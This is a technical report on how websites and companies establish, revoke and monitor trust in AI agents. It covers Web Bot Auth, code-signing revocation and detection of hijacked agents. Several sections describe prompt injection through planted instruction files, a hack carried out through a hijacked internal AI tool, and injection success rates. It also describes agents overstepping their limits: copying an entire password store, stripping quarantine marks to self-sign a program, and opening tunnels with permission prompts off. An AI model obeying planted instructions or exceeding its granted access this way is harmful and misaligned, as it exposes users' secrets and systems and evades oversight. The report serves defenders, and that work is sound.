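Payments may be better evidence than ratings. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 66 million payments by agents, worth $6.1 million, over 157 days. Its graph links buyers to the providers they have paid, much as Polonium's links machines to files. A provider gets a good rating for a buyer if chains of payments connect it to providers that the buyer already trusts. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of everything those buyers had spent, and was about 23 times harder than manipulating a standard method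 based on similar customers' choices. But the average payment was only about nine cents, so 20% may still be a small sum for a serious attacker.

All of these systems help agents choose whom to do business with. They do little to help a website recognise an intruder, because an intruder doesn't need to register or collect ratings.

### Who keeps the list

Websites already rely on a simpler form of reputation, the lists of approved bots and agents kept by companies that handle their traffic. The argument for sharing a list is much the same as for Polonium. A small shop may see a particular agent twice a year and learn almost nothing from those visits. Cloudflare sees traffic to many websites, so it could notice an agent testing stolen passwords at one shop and warn the others.

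The Web Bot Auth draft by Meunier and Major does not define a way for one website to share its assessment of an agent with another, or a way to build or maintain trust. Two shops can verify that the same agent visited them both, but they need some other channel to exchange information about it.

A related draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), would let anyone publish a registry of agents. The registry is a list of web addresses, each leading to a card on which an operator describes its agent. The card can include contact details, the agent's purpose and the expected number of requests. The registry can be as simple as a public file, and its keeper can notify websites when it adds or removes an agent. It contains no scores, and the operators write their own descriptions.

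A website can use even an unverified description of an agent by comparing it with what the agent does. *AI Identity* (2026) suggests treating identity as a running estimate of how well an agent's behaviour matches its claims. If an agent's card gives a maximum of 100 requests per second and the agent sends 5,000, the website has a reason to intervene without relying on anyone else's assessment. The comparison would miss an attacker who stays within the declared limits.

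The main worry about shared lists is that a few companies will decide which agents can use the web. Reputation systems favour whoever has the most data, and websites will probably accept the list that comes with their existing service. Microsoft, for example, runs the SmartScreen warning system, sells a signing service and owns the store whose apps never trigger the warning. Its rules may be sound, but a developer whose software triggers the warning has little choice but to deal with Microsoft. A company that kept the main list of approved agents while selling its own agents would have a similar conflict of interest.

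Reputation scores would disadvantage newcomers most, because an agent needs visits to build a record but can't get them if websites admit only agents that already have one. A start-up could run its agents through an established host and rely on the host's reputation, but this would further strengthen the large companies. Websites could instead restrict newcomers without excluding them, by letting unknown agents read public pages at a limited rate and asking for more evidence before they log in or buy anything.

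Letting every website contribute to a list would spread the power over it, but would also make false accusations easier. A shop could report a rival's agent for credential theft, and hundreds of other sites might block it before anyone checked. Reports would need evidence, such as signed requests from the agent, and whoever runs the list would need to let the agent's operator see and answer the reports. Websites would probably be safer using shared lists as warnings and letting an unlisted agent earn access through its own behaviour.

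## Revoking trust after a compromise

A reputation score falls only as evidence of bad behaviour builds up, which is too slow once a thief has an operator's private key. Revocation should withdraw trust at once. It has the longest record in code signing, where it has often come months late or failed to reach users' computers.

### How an authority revokes a code-signing certificate

Revocation takes five steps, and a failure at any of them can leave malware with a valid signature:

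1. An antivirus company, a researcher or the publisher discovers malware signed with the certificate.
2. The discoverer reports it to the certificate authority that issued the certificate.
3. The authority investigates, decides whether to revoke the certificate, and sets the date from which the revocation applies.
4. The authority publishes its decision. It adds the certificate to a revocation list, which computers download, or updates a status server, which answers questions about one certificate at a time. Most certificates point to both.
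5. A user's computer checks the server or the list when it meets a program signed with the certificate. If Windows finds a revocation, it treats the program as unsigned and warns of an unknown publisher.

Timestamps complicate the third step. Timestamped signatures stay valid after their certificates expire, so an authority may have to revoke an expired certificate and keep publishing the revocation for years. It also has to choose a revocation date. Signatures timestamped before that date stay valid, on the assumption that the rightful publisher made them before the theft.

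Suppose a certificate starts on 1 January and a thief copies its key in May. The publisher and the thief then both sign files, all with timestamps:

| Revocation date | Version 1 (1 March) | First malware (10 May) | Version 2 (1 June) | Second malware (1 July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |
| 10 May | Valid | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |
| 15 June | Valid | Valid | Valid | Invalid |

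No revocation date keeps version 2 valid while invalidating the first malware. If the authority chooses 10 May, the publisher has to sign version 2 again with a new certificate and get it to every user. The authority that revoked Realtek's certificate after Stuxnet accepted this consequence. An authority may also not know about every malicious file. If it knows about only the second malware, it may choose 1 July and leave the first one valid.

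### Delays and failures in 2017

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *The Broken Shield*, measured the whole revocation process for Windows programs. They collected 145,582 code-signing certificates and checked 215 revocation lists every day from April to September 2017. They checked daily because a list gives the date a revocation takes effect but not the date the authority published it. Authorities added 2,617 certificates to the lists during that time.

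To estimate how many abused certificates nobody had found, Kim and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to count animals. If Symantec had seen n₁ certificates that signed malware, VirusTotal had seen n₂, and p of these were the same, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / p

A small overlap suggests that each source covers only a small part of a large population. The weekly estimates ranged from 1,004 to 1,786 unrevoked certificates, on average 2.74 times as many as the two sources had found between them. The true number was probably higher, because security companies share malware samples, which makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance.

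Even after discovery, revocation was slow. For 254 certificates, the average delay between the first detection of signed malware and the published revocation was 171.4 days. The median was 38 days, because some very slow cases raised the average, the slowest taking more than four years. These figures include only certificates that authorities eventually revoked. Kim and colleagues could not tell whether authorities received reports late or acted on them slowly.

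Authorities also sometimes set revocation dates too late to be effective. In 132 of 5,410 revocations, the date fell after the certificate had expired, so the revocation affected no properly timestamped program. In a separate sample of 891 revocations, 45 dates were too late, by up to 1,019 days, which left 250 malicious files with valid signatures. The paper's summary gives higher counts, 62 certificates and 402 files, without explaining the difference.

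The last two steps failed in several ways:

| Failure | Number found | Effect on Windows |
|---|---|---|
| The certificate named no list or status server | 788 certificates | Windows could not check it |
| The revocation list was never available | 13 lists | Windows could not use the list |
| The authority added a certificate to a list and later removed it | 278 certificates | Malware could become valid again if there was no status server |
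| The list and the status server disagreed | 19 certificates | Windows believed the server and accepted the malware |

Windows made these failures more serious by trusting a certificate when it couldn't check whether the certificate had been revoked. Microsoft had a practical reason, since computers are often offline. Kim and colleagues recommended refusing programs whose certificates can't be checked, but then a network fault could stop people from using legitimate software. Websites that check agents' signatures face the same choice when an operator's key directory is offline.

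### What has changed since 2018

The *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026) of the CA/Browser Forum, an industry group of certificate authorities and software companies, gives authorities 24 hours to revoke a certificate after they obtain evidence of a stolen key or reasonable assurance that someone used the certificate to sign suspect code, down from the seven days described in the 2018 study. Authorities should also backdate a revocation where appropriate, preferably to the earliest suspected date of a theft. Backdating should leave less malware with a valid signature, but it will also invalidate a larger number of legitimate programs.

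The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025) also reduced the maximum lifetime of certificates. According to Coclin (2025), in *Understanding the New Code-Signing Certificate Validity Change*, the limit falls from 39 months to 460 days from March 2026. The shorter limit may have little effect on impostors, since most of the abused certificates in Zhao and colleagues' study already lasted only about a year.

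A revocation can still take days to reach the computers that rely on a certificate. Authorities need to reissue their revocation lists only once every seven days, and a list can remain current for up to ten. An authority could apparently meet the 24-hour deadline while some computers went on trusting the certificate for another week. The deadline also starts only when the authority has evidence of a compromise, so it doesn't help with compromises that nobody has discovered. Only a new measurement like the one from 2017 could establish how quickly authorities revoke certificates in practice.

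### Removing an agent's key from its directory

Web Bot Auth has no certificate authority, so revocation has fewer steps. If a thief copies the signing key of agent.example, the operator removes that key from its key directory and adds a new one. Each website stores a copy of the directory and keeps accepting the stolen key until it refreshes that copy. Meunier and Major write that removing a key "is not a revocation mechanism" and that their draft does not define one, so the operator has no way within the protocol to warn websites sooner.

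The operator can tell websites how long to keep their copies of the directory. The draft's example directory allows 24 hours. With a five-minute limit, a busy website might have to fetch the directory 288 times a day.

Some websites may accept a stolen key for longer than the operator intended:

- **The directory may be offline.** Meunier and Major forbid websites from discarding a stored key because a fetch failed, since a brief fault could otherwise disable an honest agent everywhere. A thief who could keep the directory offline might therefore keep the stolen key working.
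- **The website may have started a session.** To save computing time, a site can check one signature and then issue a temporary pass for later requests. Unless the site limits the pass, it can outlast the signature, and perhaps the key.
- **The website may use someone else's list of keys.** It then has to wait for the keeper of that list to publish a new version.

An agent that sends requests often may shorten the wait. When a website receives a request signed with the new key, it may fetch the directory to find that key, and the fetched directory would no longer list the old one. The draft permits this fetch but does not require it.

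Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only measure that works faster than removing the key. Short lifetimes limit the replay of captured requests, but they don't help against a thief who has the private key and can sign every new request.

Websites also have to deal with requests they accepted before they learned of the theft. A shop would want to know which of last week's orders might have come from the thief. In code signing, the revocation date provides a cut-off for deciding which signatures to trust. Web Bot Auth has no equivalent, so the operator would have to announce the suspected date of the theft in some other way.

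### A hypothetical 32-hour exposure

Suppose the operator of agent.example takes 6 hours to detect the theft and 2 hours to remove the key, and websites keep their copies of the directory for up to 24 hours. These figures are invented for illustration. The longest time for which a website could accept the stolen key is

6 + 2 + 24 = 32 hours

That applies to a website that refreshed its copy just before the operator removed the key. If websites refresh at evenly spread times, the average is 20 hours. Shorter storage times help at first, but then the time to detect and remove the key matters more:

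| How long websites keep a copy | Longest exposure | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 32 hours | 20 hours |
| 1 hour | 9 hours | 8.5 hours |
| 5 minutes | 8 hours 5 minutes | about 8 hours |

An attacker can do a lot in 32 hours. The coding agent that Sysdig recorded completed five turns in ten seconds, a rate that would produce 57,600 turns in that time. The credential-stuffing attack that Cequence described averaged about 2,500 visits an hour, or roughly 79,000 in 32 hours. A website might slow such an attack by limiting requests.

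The benefit of faster revocation depends on the attack. If a thief is testing passwords at a steady rate, halving the exposure time roughly halves the number of attempts. If the thief wants one file or one payment, the attack may be over before anyone detects it. Two of the thieves who took hrbrmstr's decoy credentials tried to use them within about ten seconds.

### Why an agent can continue after an order to stop

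Revocation can also fail inside a company. Suppose Dana cancels an agent's permission to change files and databases. The agent reaches these through gateways, which are programs that check its permission before passing a command to a tool. Each gateway keeps its own copy of the permission to save time, so the cancellation has to reach every copy.

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide this process into six stages:

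| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The system that issued the permission has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | It has queued a signed message for delivery |
| C2 | A receiver has acknowledged the message |
| C3 | The receiver has checked and stored the message |
| C4 | Every gateway has blocked the permission and confirmed this |
| C5 | The files and databases show no further changes from the agent during a set period |

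A system might report success at C2 or C3, even though the gateways may not have changed anything. Liu and colleagues prove that no monitor can determine from the first four stages alone whether revocation is complete. Two cases can have identical records up to C3. In the first, every gateway blocks the agent. In the second, the message fails to reach one gateway, which lets a command through. Because the monitor has the same information in both cases, it must report the same result, and if it reports "complete", it is wrong in the second.

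A test on real machines used eight gateways and two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. Keycloak, an open-source system for managing logins, sent the revocations. A firewall rule then cut the second receiver off from its gateways but still let messages reach the receiver. The receiver acknowledged and stored each revocation as usual.

Liu and colleagues then sent 225 commands, each meant to create a file or a database entry. The four disconnected gateways allowed all 112 commands sent to them, while the others blocked the remaining 113. The same thing happened in all 30 rounds, and in 30 more on a second set of machines. When the researchers removed the firewall rule, all the gateways blocked the agent's commands. The number of allowed commands depended on which gateways the researchers chose to disconnect, so it does not show how often such failures happen in practice.

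A second experiment used a live agent that chose its own commands. Liu and colleagues revoked its permission after its first command had finished. In 20 runs where the revocation was delivered, the agent tried 31 more commands, and the gateways blocked them all. In 20 runs where delivery failed, it made 344 more calls and changed files or databases 145 times. The difference was partly because the agent tended to give up when blocked and keep working otherwise. The agent used GPT-4.1 mini, an old and small model, and few runs completed their tasks correctly. A more capable agent could probably do more damage in the same time.

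Resending the message may not fix the problem. Once a receiver has acknowledged a revocation, Keycloak no longer treats it as waiting for delivery and won't return it in response to a later request for waiting messages. A better system would keep trying until the gateways themselves confirmed the block. In a simulation of 1,000 gateways with 20% of the normal delivery channel suppressed, adding an independent repair route left 0.9 unauthorised calls per gateway, compared with 51 when gateways polled a log. At 50% suppression, the repair route needed more messages than the study's limit allowed.

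Liu and colleagues also built a monitor that declares a revocation complete only at C5. It made no mistakes in eight test cases, only one of which was truly complete. A rule that stopped at C3 wrongly declared seven cases complete, and one that stopped at C4 wrongly declared five complete. Liu and colleagues designed the cases themselves, and the monitor cannot check gateways that have not been reported to it. Pausing the agent until every known gateway has confirmed the block is still a sensible rule for companies to follow in serious incidents.

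Blocking new commands to a compromised agent does not undo what it has already done. If the agent has emailed a gift-card code to a stranger, cancelling its permission won't bring the code back. If it has scheduled a program to run overnight, someone has to find and remove that task. Other agents that it started may have their own credentials. Whoever responds to the incident therefore needs a way to stop the agent and a list of what it has sent, scheduled and started.

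### What to revoke

A defender can withdraw trust from one user's permission, one running copy of an agent, an operator's key or a whole product:

| What to revoke | When it fits | Who else loses access |
|---|---|---|
| One user's permission | The user gave too much access or no longer wants the agent to act | Usually nobody |
| One running copy | Someone has hijacked that copy | Anyone relying on its current task |
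| The operator's key | Someone has stolen the key | Everyone whose agent uses the key, until the operator replaces it |
| The whole product | The agent has a serious flaw, or its publisher is malicious | Every user |

Revoking trust in too small a unit, such as a single copy of an agent, can let an attack continue. If hidden text on a product page hijacks Dana's shopping agent, stopping that copy protects Dana, but the same page can hijack the next customer's agent. Someone has to remove the text or fix the agent. Replacing the operator's key would not help, because the hijacked agent would sign with the new key.

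Revoking trust too broadly harms people who had nothing to do with the attack. Suppose 5,000 customers of a hosting company share one signing key, and one of them uses an agent to test stolen passwords. A website that blocks the key also blocks the other 4,999. Customers of Amazon's AgentCore currently share a key in this way. Meunier and Major advise operators to use separate keys and directories for agents that they want websites to tell apart.

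A stolen key causes less disruption than abuse by a customer. Under Web Bot Auth, an operator can replace the key and keep its identity, and its honest customers may hardly notice. Theft is more disruptive for a software publisher, because revoking the publisher's certificate can invalidate programs that people have already installed.

The more people depend on an agent, the harder it becomes to block. A shop that refuses a popular shopping agent turns away paying customers, and an operator that stops its own agent loses revenue and draws attention to the problem. In code signing, the CA/Browser Forum already lets a certificate authority delay a revocation when a software supplier requests it because immediate revocation could do widespread harm. Such a delay may sometimes be right, but it means that the certificates with the most users can take the longest to revoke.

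A milder option is for websites to let a suspect agent read public pages but refuse its logins and payments until the operator has dealt with the problem. Websites judge each request as it arrives, so they can restrict an agent for an afternoon and restore access later. Code-signing authorities cannot suspend a certificate temporarily, because the CA/Browser Forum has banned this since September 2023.

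If the signature algorithm itself is weak, revoking keys will not help, and operators and websites would have to move to a new algorithm together. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reports that unreleased models found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It names no algorithms, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether any signing system needs replacing.

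### What short-lived credentials can stop

A credential that expires quickly needs no revocation message. If Dana's agent receives a new access token every 15 minutes, a thief who copies one can use it for 15 minutes at most. Expiry also limits the failure that Liu and colleagues studied, because a gateway that never receives a revocation message should still refuse an expired token if it checks the expiry time. The drawback is that if the system that issues the tokens goes offline, every agent soon stops working.

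A hijacked agent can renew its token as usual because its program, account and key still pass the issuer's checks. Over 32 hours, it could obtain 128 genuine tokens in a row. Anyone who steals the key or password used to request tokens can do the same.

Short credential lifetimes help against a hijacked agent only once someone notices the hijack. The issuer can then refuse the next renewal, and the agent loses access within 15 minutes, even at a gateway that never received the revocation message.

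## Detecting a hijacked agent that carries a valid signature

An issuer can refuse to renew a hijacked agent's credentials only after someone notices the hijack. Identity checks do not reveal it, because the program, key and account are all genuine and only the instructions come from an outsider.

A piece of evidence E changes the odds that someone has hijacked an agent as follows:

odds after E = odds before E × P(E given hijacked) / P(E given normal)

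A hijacked agent is as likely as a normal one to have a valid signature, so a valid signature has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds that the agent has been hijacked. The defender needs evidence with a ratio far from 1, which has to come from the agent's actions or instructions.

*AI coding agents are running on your machines* (Hernández and Lo Prete, 2026) explains that agents can be hijacked because a language model receives the user's request and any outside material through the same channel, with no robust way to separate instructions from data. The hijack happens inside the model, where endpoint software can't observe it. But to do the attacker's work, the agent must still read files, start programs and open connections, and the operating system can record these actions.

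### Two cases from October 2026

Coding agents often read and follow an instruction file in the folder where they start. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes how the company's software stopped a customer's coding agent from installing a malicious package. Its researchers traced the instruction to install the package to a file in the customer's Downloads folder, written to look like ordinary engineering notes. Nobody knew how the file got there, though Forever showed that a website could have planted it without the user's approval.

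The attack was detected because researchers had already identified the package as malicious, after it had gone unnoticed for about two years. A new package would have had no such record, and the agent's signature would have been valid either way. This account comes from Forever, which sells protection for agents. Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed.

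The second case is the theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, in which the attackers used one of the company's own AI tools. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the exchange's incident report. In June an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who else worked on the wallets. In September they offered another engineer a fake job and sent a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used that engineer's computer, together with the internal AI tool, to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets.

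*It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) calls the AI tool hijacked. Constantin does not explain how the attackers steered it. They may have planted instructions for it to read or typed requests on the engineer's computer. Either would make it a hijacked agent, since a genuine tool was working for an outsider, but a prompt injection filter would not catch typed requests. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* quotes Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, as saying that no other step of the attack required an AI model.

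The stolen transfers presumably carried valid signatures too, because Binance's own service signed them. Once the theft began, the attackers took 233 million units of one currency within four minutes. They had misused the AI tool nine days earlier, so an alert about the tool would have been far more useful than one about the transfers.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

AI companies test their models' resistance to prompt injection and publish the results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Rates from Anthropic's cards appear in VentureBeat, *Prompt Injection Robustness* (a set of notes on the tests), and the agency Digital Applied's review of the Claude Fable 5 card (2026).

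| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, within 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | The same, with extra safeguards | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | Using a browser | 80.41% |
| Opus 4.6 | The same, with extra safeguards | 7.43% |
| Mythos Preview | Operating a computer, one attempt | 0.43% |
| Mythos Preview | Using a browser | 0.68% |
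| Opus 4.8 | Coding, with attacks adapted to the model | 2.09% |
| Fable 5 | Coding, with attacks adapted to the model | 0.41% |

The tests differ, so rows are comparable only within the same task, where the improvement is large. Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026 and Fable 5 from June. The browser result for Mythos Preview was one success in 148, and the extra safeguards reduced it to zero. Anthropic says in its system card for Opus 5 that the model's largest agent safety gains over Opus 4.8 were in resisting prompt injection. In the card for Mythos 5, it reports the best result so far on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

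Single-attempt rates understate the risk from a persistent attacker. For Opus 4.6, the attack success rate rose from 17.8% with one attempt to 78.6% with 200. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, an attacker with 200 attempts would almost always succeed, so the lower figure suggests that the model resisted some attacks however often the attacker tried. An attacker who tries only once per agent can still succeed by targeting many agents. If 10,000 agents read a page with planted instructions and 0.41% obeyed, the attacker would control 41 of them.

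How often prompt injection succeeds also depends on where the instructions appear. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacks came directly through chat, but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content. An agent with a browser and an email account spends most of its time reading outside content.

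Forever's own tests produced much higher rates than the 0.41% to 2.09% in the table for models newer than Opus 4.6. *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* reports that Codex followed the planted file in more than 90% of attempts. Claude Code did so in about half, as rulestack reports in *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads*. The rates are probably higher because agents are supposed to obey instruction files, whereas most prompt injection tests hide the text in material that the agent should treat only as information. A model could therefore do very well on the tests in a system card and still follow a planted instruction file.

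### Elastic's investigation of a signed agent

In July 2026, Elastic investigated a case that shows how hard it can be to recognise a hijack from endpoint records. It involved a developer's Mac where Claude Code, a genuine signed program, was already in regular use. Analysts found the Mac on 23 July through two searches, one starting from a domain with a bad reputation on VirusTotal that a program running under the agent had contacted, and the other from a cluster of behavioural alerts.

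The Mac had been setting off alerts for days. On 20 July Elastic's software classed VPN and tunnel programs on it as malicious. On 21 July a Python script contacted an analytics site, and a general-purpose utility changed the file where Claude Code keeps long-term notes. Alerts about the agent starting other programs rose sharply on 22 July.

Much of what followed involved tunnels. A tunnel program makes an outgoing connection to an internet service, and the service gives it a public web address. Anyone with the address can then reach a program on the laptop, even though the firewall still blocks ordinary incoming connections. Developers use tunnels to show colleagues unfinished websites, but intruders also use them to get back into a computer.

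On 23 July the agent was running with its permission requests switched off. Programs that it had started then did the following:

1. They tried a login page at a tunnel address until it responded, sent it a username and password, and downloaded figures labelled "spend" and "ads".
2. They opened a second tunnel, which published a program on the Mac to the internet.
3. They installed LaunchAgents, files that make macOS start programs automatically. These kept the tunnels open, and one ran a check every 60 seconds.
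4. They looked for related programs that were already running.

Several rules fired, but none covered the whole sequence:

| Activity | Rule or alert |
|---|---|
| Sending the password to the tunnel address | Unusual Network Connection to Suspicious Top Level Domain |
| Opening the second tunnel | Unusual Network Connection to Suspicious Web Service |
| Installing the LaunchAgents | Persistence via GenAI Tool |
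| Looking for running programs | Process Discovery via Built-In Applications |
| The agent starting other programs | GenAI or MCP Server Child Process Execution |
| Another tunnel program on the Mac, ngrok | Malicious file alert |

The child-process rule is mainly useful for context, because it also fires on routine work such as checking which files have changed. The persistence rule produced one of the alerts that led analysts to the case. That rule depends on knowing that an AI tool was involved.

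Reputation data was inconclusive. VirusTotal flags the tunnel services because criminals abuse them, but they also have many honest users. A service's bad reputation reflects all its customers, so it is weak evidence about this one. VirusTotal labels ngrok as adware or a hacking tool, which is accurate for some uses and misleading for others. Elastic also warns that a malware label on a commercial VPN program may be a false alarm.

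Elastic left two explanations open. In the first, a developer was using Claude Code to run a private dashboard, perhaps for advertising spending, and wanted to reach it from elsewhere. The repeated login attempts checked that the site was working. In the second, someone was using the agent to gain lasting access to an exposed service, and the repeated attempts resembled malware checking in with its controller. The script also contained the Russian word for "check", which a Russian-speaking developer would write but an analyst could easily take as a sign of a foreign attacker.

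The developer's prompts might have settled the question, but Elastic's account does not include them. Some of the response would be the same either way. The session had put a password in command lines, where other software could record it, and had opened a program on the laptop to the internet through a tunnel. Elastic recommends treating such activity as high severity even when it looks like a developer's improvised administration. A defender could close the tunnel and change the password before working out who had asked for the session's actions.

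Elastic also reviewed shorter cases on other machines. In one, endpoint software blocked a Cursor session's attempt to copy decrypted passwords from the Mac's password store. In another, Claude Code downloaded an unsigned program and tried to remove the mark that macOS puts on downloaded files and give the program a makeshift signature. If a rule accepted any signature without checking for a trusted certificate, an agent could satisfy it this way without anyone's approval.

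### What an exemption saves and what it hides

A security team that investigated every alert as carefully as Elastic did would soon run out of time. The 685% rise in AI-related alerts between February and June 2026 comes from *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, a report by Intezer, which sells automated alert triage. Intezer reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from many companies and found that about 73,000, or 0.43%, were AI-related. It describes the 685% once as growth in that share and elsewhere as growth in the number of alerts. If the second description is correct, there were nearly eight times as many AI-related alerts in June as in February.

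Intezer sorted the 73,000 alerts into three categories:

| Category | Definition | Share | Per 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Legitimate activity that set off a rule written before AI agents existed | 94.1% | 941 |
| Security risk | A genuine exposure, but not a compromise | 5.8% | 58 |
| Real attack | A confirmed compromise | 0.02% | 0.2 |

Most of the 58 genuine risks did not involve a hijacked agent. The main risk was agents running with permission requests switched off, as in the Elastic case. Intezer also describes an agent that needed one secret from a Mac's password store and copied all of them to a temporary file. No attacker was involved, but the file briefly exposed the secrets the agent didn't need.

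The confirmed attacks were phishing emails that used the names of AI companies as bait, and none came from a company's own agent. Finding no hijacked agent among 73,000 independent alerts would be consistent with a true rate of up to about one in 24,000, but these alerts were not independent, since many came from the same rules and customers. The data also exclude any hijack that set off no alert. Hijacked agents still seem to have been rare among the alerts that companies received in early 2026.

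Suppose a company exempts signed agents from its rules. Let n be the share of false alarms that come from signed agents, and g the share of genuine risks that do. For every 1,000 AI-related alerts, the exemption removes 941n false alarms and hides 58g genuine risks. Intezer does not publish n or g, so the table shows results for three values of g, assuming n is 90%.

| Genuine risks under signed agents (g) | False alarms removed | Genuine risks hidden | Share of remaining alerts that are genuine |
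|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 847 | 12 | 33% |
| 50% | 847 | 29 | 24% |
| 90% | 847 | 52 | 5.8% |

In the last row, the exemption removes nine-tenths of both the genuine and the false alerts, so the remaining alerts are no more likely to be genuine than before. Deleting nine-tenths of the alerts at random would have worked as well. An exemption makes the remaining alerts more likely to be genuine only if g is smaller than n. The last row may be the most realistic, because most of Intezer's examples of genuine risk involve ordinary coding agents, many of them signed.

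If each alert takes ten minutes to review, removing 847 false alarms would save about 141 hours of work. In the last row, the company would miss one genuine risk for every 16 false alarms it avoided, so the exemption would be worthwhile only if missing a risk did less harm than losing about 2.7 hours of an analyst's time. A copied password store could easily do more harm than that.

The saving is also smaller for a company that already uses automated triage. Intezer's system closed 81.7% of AI-related alerts by itself and passed 5.4%, or 54 in every 1,000, to an analyst. That is close to the number of genuine risks, but Intezer does not show that the alerts passed to an analyst were the genuine risks.

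### Three policies for signed agents

One policy is to exempt signed agents from alerts, because too many alerts can hide an attack as effectively as too few. Intezer found that 77% to 99% of alerts from the noisiest rules were benign, and warns that a team that treats every agent action as a possible intrusion will exhaust itself and be less likely to notice a dangerous one. But a blanket exemption would have silenced most of the alerts in the Elastic case. It would also give intruders a reason to work through a signed agent whenever they found one on a victim's computer.

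Narrow exemptions are easier to defend. Anthropic's genuine Claude Desktop installer set off a ransomware rule at several of Intezer's customers. A company can reasonably exempt the signed installer from that rule, because the publisher's code determines nearly everything an installer does. That reason doesn't apply to the agent it installs, because the agent's actions depend on its instructions.

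A company could instead ignore signatures and apply the same rules to every program. Hernández and Lo Prete support part of this approach. They base their rules on what a program does rather than how an attacker gained control, because different attacks often end with the same action, such as an agent reading a file it should not. They add that many existing rules against intruders' connections and data theft work on agents without changes. The approach also covers unsigned agents, and an attacker gains nothing by faking or borrowing an identity.

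Analysts would then face the full volume of noise and lose information they need. Before AI agents, activity that a computer's owner knew nothing about usually suggested that an intruder had taken over. Now an agent can cause the same activity while working for the owner. Intezer therefore advises analysts to establish first whether an agent carried out the action, which a reliable signature could help them do.

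**The signature can serve as context.** Under this approach, a valid signature lowers the priority of routine alerts but never suppresses alerts for severe outcomes, such as copying a password store, opening the computer to the internet or setting a program to restart automatically. Elastic recommends a similar approach, which keeps these alerts prominent even when the activity comes from a trusted agent, and treats the record of programs the agent started as background until a severe outcome appears. Sophos likewise keeps blocking some actions no matter who starts them.

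The list has to be based on what happened, because existing severity labels are unreliable for agents. One rule at one customer produced 55% of the AI-related alerts that Intezer's system rated critical. The rule was flagging a coding agent's harmless setup of a command-line environment.

The next table compares the policies for 1,000 AI-related alerts. It assumes that signed agents produce 90% of the noise and 90% of the genuine risks, and that the rules for severe outcomes keep 10% of those agents' noise and 80% of their genuine risks. The 10% and 80% figures are invented.

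| Policy | Alerts to review | Genuine risks among them | Genuine risks hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt signed agents | 100 | 6 | 52 |
| Ignore signatures | 999 | 58 | 0 |
| Use the signature as context | 226 | 48 | 10 |

Ignoring signatures looks best if the team can review all 999 alerts. If it has time for only 226 and picks them at random, it finds about 13 genuine risks, compared with 48 under the context policy. Even if the severe rules caught only 40% of the signed agents' genuine risks, the team would find about 27.

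The context policy relies on a list of actions that someone has to choose, and an attacker who knows the list can avoid those actions, for example by having the agent copy source code to an ordinary website. Some severe outcomes are also part of normal development. Intezer found an AI code editor that had opened a tunnel with the user's own account, apparently for an innocent purpose. The developer may find the alert annoying, but the tunnel exposed the computer, so the company had reason to ask about it.

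This policy is probably the best choice for most companies that run coding agents. A company with few agents and enough analysts could reasonably ignore signatures. A broad exemption would do little harm on a test machine with no valuable data and no access to other systems.

### A separate baseline for each agent

A reliable label can also help a defender notice attacks that general rules would miss. Coding agents keep login tokens in known folders, and Hernández and Lo Prete have a rule that fires when any program outside an agent's own group of processes touches its folder. Applying the rule requires knowing which processes belong to the agent. Labels can prevent false alarms too. Elastic notes that Claude Code normally reads its own login token from the Mac's password store, which would suggest theft if an unrelated program did it.

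Signatures supply only part of the label. Claude Code and Codex run as their own programs, but Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, runs inside Node.js, a general-purpose program that many other tools also use. Hernández and Lo Prete had to work out a separate way to identify each agent, using its installation path and process tree. A label also has to cover the programs that an agent starts. For example, Elastic could not be sure whether the utility that changed Claude Code's notes was working for the agent. Giving agents separate accounts would make this easier.

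With a label, a defender can build a baseline for each agent, meaning a record of what it normally does, and look for departures from it. Suppose a company runs equal numbers of sessions with two agents. One writes code and contacts an unfamiliar website in 40% of normal sessions. The other processes invoices and does so in 0.1%. Suppose also that attackers have hijacked one session in 10,000 of each kind, and that half of the hijacked sessions contact an unfamiliar website. The formula at the start of the section then gives the chance that a session with such a contact has been hijacked:

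| Baseline | Normal sessions with an unfamiliar contact | Chance of a hijack after such a contact |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents together | About 20% | 1 in 4,000 |
| Coding agent | 40% | 1 in 8,000 |
| Invoice agent | 0.1% | 1 in 21 |

A shared baseline hides how unusual the contact is for the invoice agent. With a separate baseline for each agent, an analyst could investigate every such contact by the invoice agent and would need to check about 21 to find a hijack. Separate baselines barely help with the coding agent, because visiting unfamiliar sites is part of its job.

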